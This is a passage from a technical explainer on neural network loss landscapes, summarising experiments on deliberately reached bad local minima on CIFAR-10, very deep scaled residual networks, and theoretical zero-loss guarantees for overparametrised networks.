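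Part of the trend arises because deeper networks have more weights. For the formula to give zero loss for any targets, the network needs at least as many weights as there are output values, which is 5,000 for the synthetic data. With ten inputs and 50 units per layer, a network with one hidden layer has 550 weights and one with three has 5,550. Widening the layers would supply the missing weights just as well.

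### Searching for bad minima on purpose

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, looked for bad local minima in realistic classifiers. They first proved that the previous section's construction, which gives a deep ReLU network the local minima of a linear model, works for any continuous loss and any number of outputs. The rank of the linear model's matrix cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. They assume that the network can do better than a linear model, which is true on the usual benchmarks.

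To test this on CIFAR-10, they trained a linear classifier to a loss of 1.57 and a test accuracy of 40.53%. They then set the weights of a multilayer network to compute roughly the same function and trained the whole network. They also tried starting points with unusually large constants.

| Starting point | Loss at the start | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random weights | 4.596 | 0.006 |
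| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 |
| Constants raised by 20 | 31.204 | 2.330 |
| Random constants between −50 and 50 | 51.445 | 2.315 |
| Random constants between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.209 | 0.220 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, so the runs in the third and fourth rows ended slightly worse than uniform guessing. With smaller constants, training gave a poor result only without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

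Goldblum and colleagues checked the end points by estimating the gradient and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which is negative if the loss curves downwards in some direction. After training from the linear classifier, the gradient had a length of 0.04 and the estimated eigenvalue was 0.016. The true eigenvalue cannot be positive where the gradient is exactly zero, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. So the check rules out strong downward curvature, but it cannot distinguish a local minimum from a flat saddle point. For this starting point, though, the theorem guarantees that a local minimum with the loss of the best linear classifier exists.

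The largest eigenvalue, which measures the sharpest curvature, was about 113,600 at this end point, compared with 24 after ordinary training. Gradient descent moves away from a minimum if its step size exceeds 2 divided by that eigenvalue, a limit of about 0.000018 here. Only runs with very small steps can stay at such sharp minima, which may help explain why ordinary training avoids them.

The results for ResNet-18 were similar. From its usual starting weights, it reached a training loss of 0.00014 on CIFAR-10. From all-zero weights or unusually large constants, it ended between 2.302 and 2.307, the level of uniform guessing. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding losses were 0.0003 and 4.605, which is ln 100. For these runs the paper reports only losses and gradients, which are not enough to determine what kind of point training had reached. Some of the bad end points had gradients hundreds of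 times smaller than that of the good one, but a saddle point or a plateau would also have a small gradient.

A low training loss does not confirm a theorem about all local minima, as these pairs of runs show. The same network, trained on the same images, ended with a loss of 0.00014 or 2.30 depending on its starting weights. Experimenters who used only the usual starting weights would not have seen the poor end points. Ten successful runs from the usual random starts would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%, and a bad minimum reached from one start in a million would still refute the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are easy to reach with poor settings, and that training avoids them because practitioners have tuned initial weights and methods over time.

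### Networks with hundreds or thousands of layers

Dherin and Munn trained residual networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 blocks of two convolutions each on CIFAR-10. They multiplied each block's correction by a fixed factor and, for each setting, chose the best of ten learning rates, averaging over five random starts. The table gives test accuracy, where n is the number of blocks.

| Factor and normalisation | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
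|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1, without | 85.2% | did not train | did not train |
| 1/n, without | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| 1/√n, without | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The unscaled networks with 100 and 1,000 blocks froze or diverged at their random starting weights. This failure is not evidence of bad local minima, because a run that diverges at the start has not reached a local minimum. In a separate experiment with 16 blocks and a fixed learning rate of 0.3, every scaling factor tried above 1/√16 = 0.25 also failed. The 10-block network with a factor of 1 did train after a search for a suitable learning rate, which suggests that the step size is part of the problem.

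The table gives accuracies rather than training losses, so we cannot tell from it how closely the deepest networks fitted the training data. The 1,000-block networks also had half as many channels as the others, because of memory limits. The 16-block experiment did include training loss. With a factor of 0, which removes the blocks altogether, the loss levelled off above 1. As the factor grew, the networks fitted the training data more closely, and those with the larger factors fitted it completely.

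A residual network can compute anything that its shallower versions can, so one could train a shallow network, add blocks that initially leave their input unchanged, and continue training. With small enough steps, gradient descent would then never end with a higher loss than the shallow network's. *Identity-Paired Progressive Depth Training* (Hadjidimoulas, Patel and Kyrillidis, 2026) used a similar method on quantum circuits with adjustable settings, not neural networks. Results kept improving as layers were added, even when the extra layers did not let the circuit reach any new states.

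Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, prove that adding depth to networks without skip connections can make training harder even when zero loss is attainable. They assume that the input and all hidden layers have the same dimension, which exceeds the number of training examples. Zero square loss is then attainable for almost all data, and they construct weights that achieve it without training. Linear regression would already fit the data in this setting, so depth is unnecessary.

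When the derivative matrix from the projection formula has full rank, there are no bad stopping points. In deep networks the matrix can lose rank, which may redirect gradient descent or prevent it from reaching zero loss. The gradient also contains products of the activation's derivatives, with up to one factor per hidden layer. If every derivative is ½, the product over 50 layers is about 10⁻¹⁵, and training nearly stops even though no local minimum is nearby. Chen and Moore add that the set of weights where the rank drops typically has zero volume. Training with finite steps will almost surely jump over this set, but may then leave the path that the idealised analysis predicts.

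These results are theoretical, and their main condition excludes most image data. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the 50,000 training examples. Chen and Moore also cite earlier results showing that a network with too few weights to fit arbitrary data can still reach zero loss if the examples form sufficiently tight clusters and the network has at least as many hidden layers as there are classes. The construction does not show that training would find this perfect fit.
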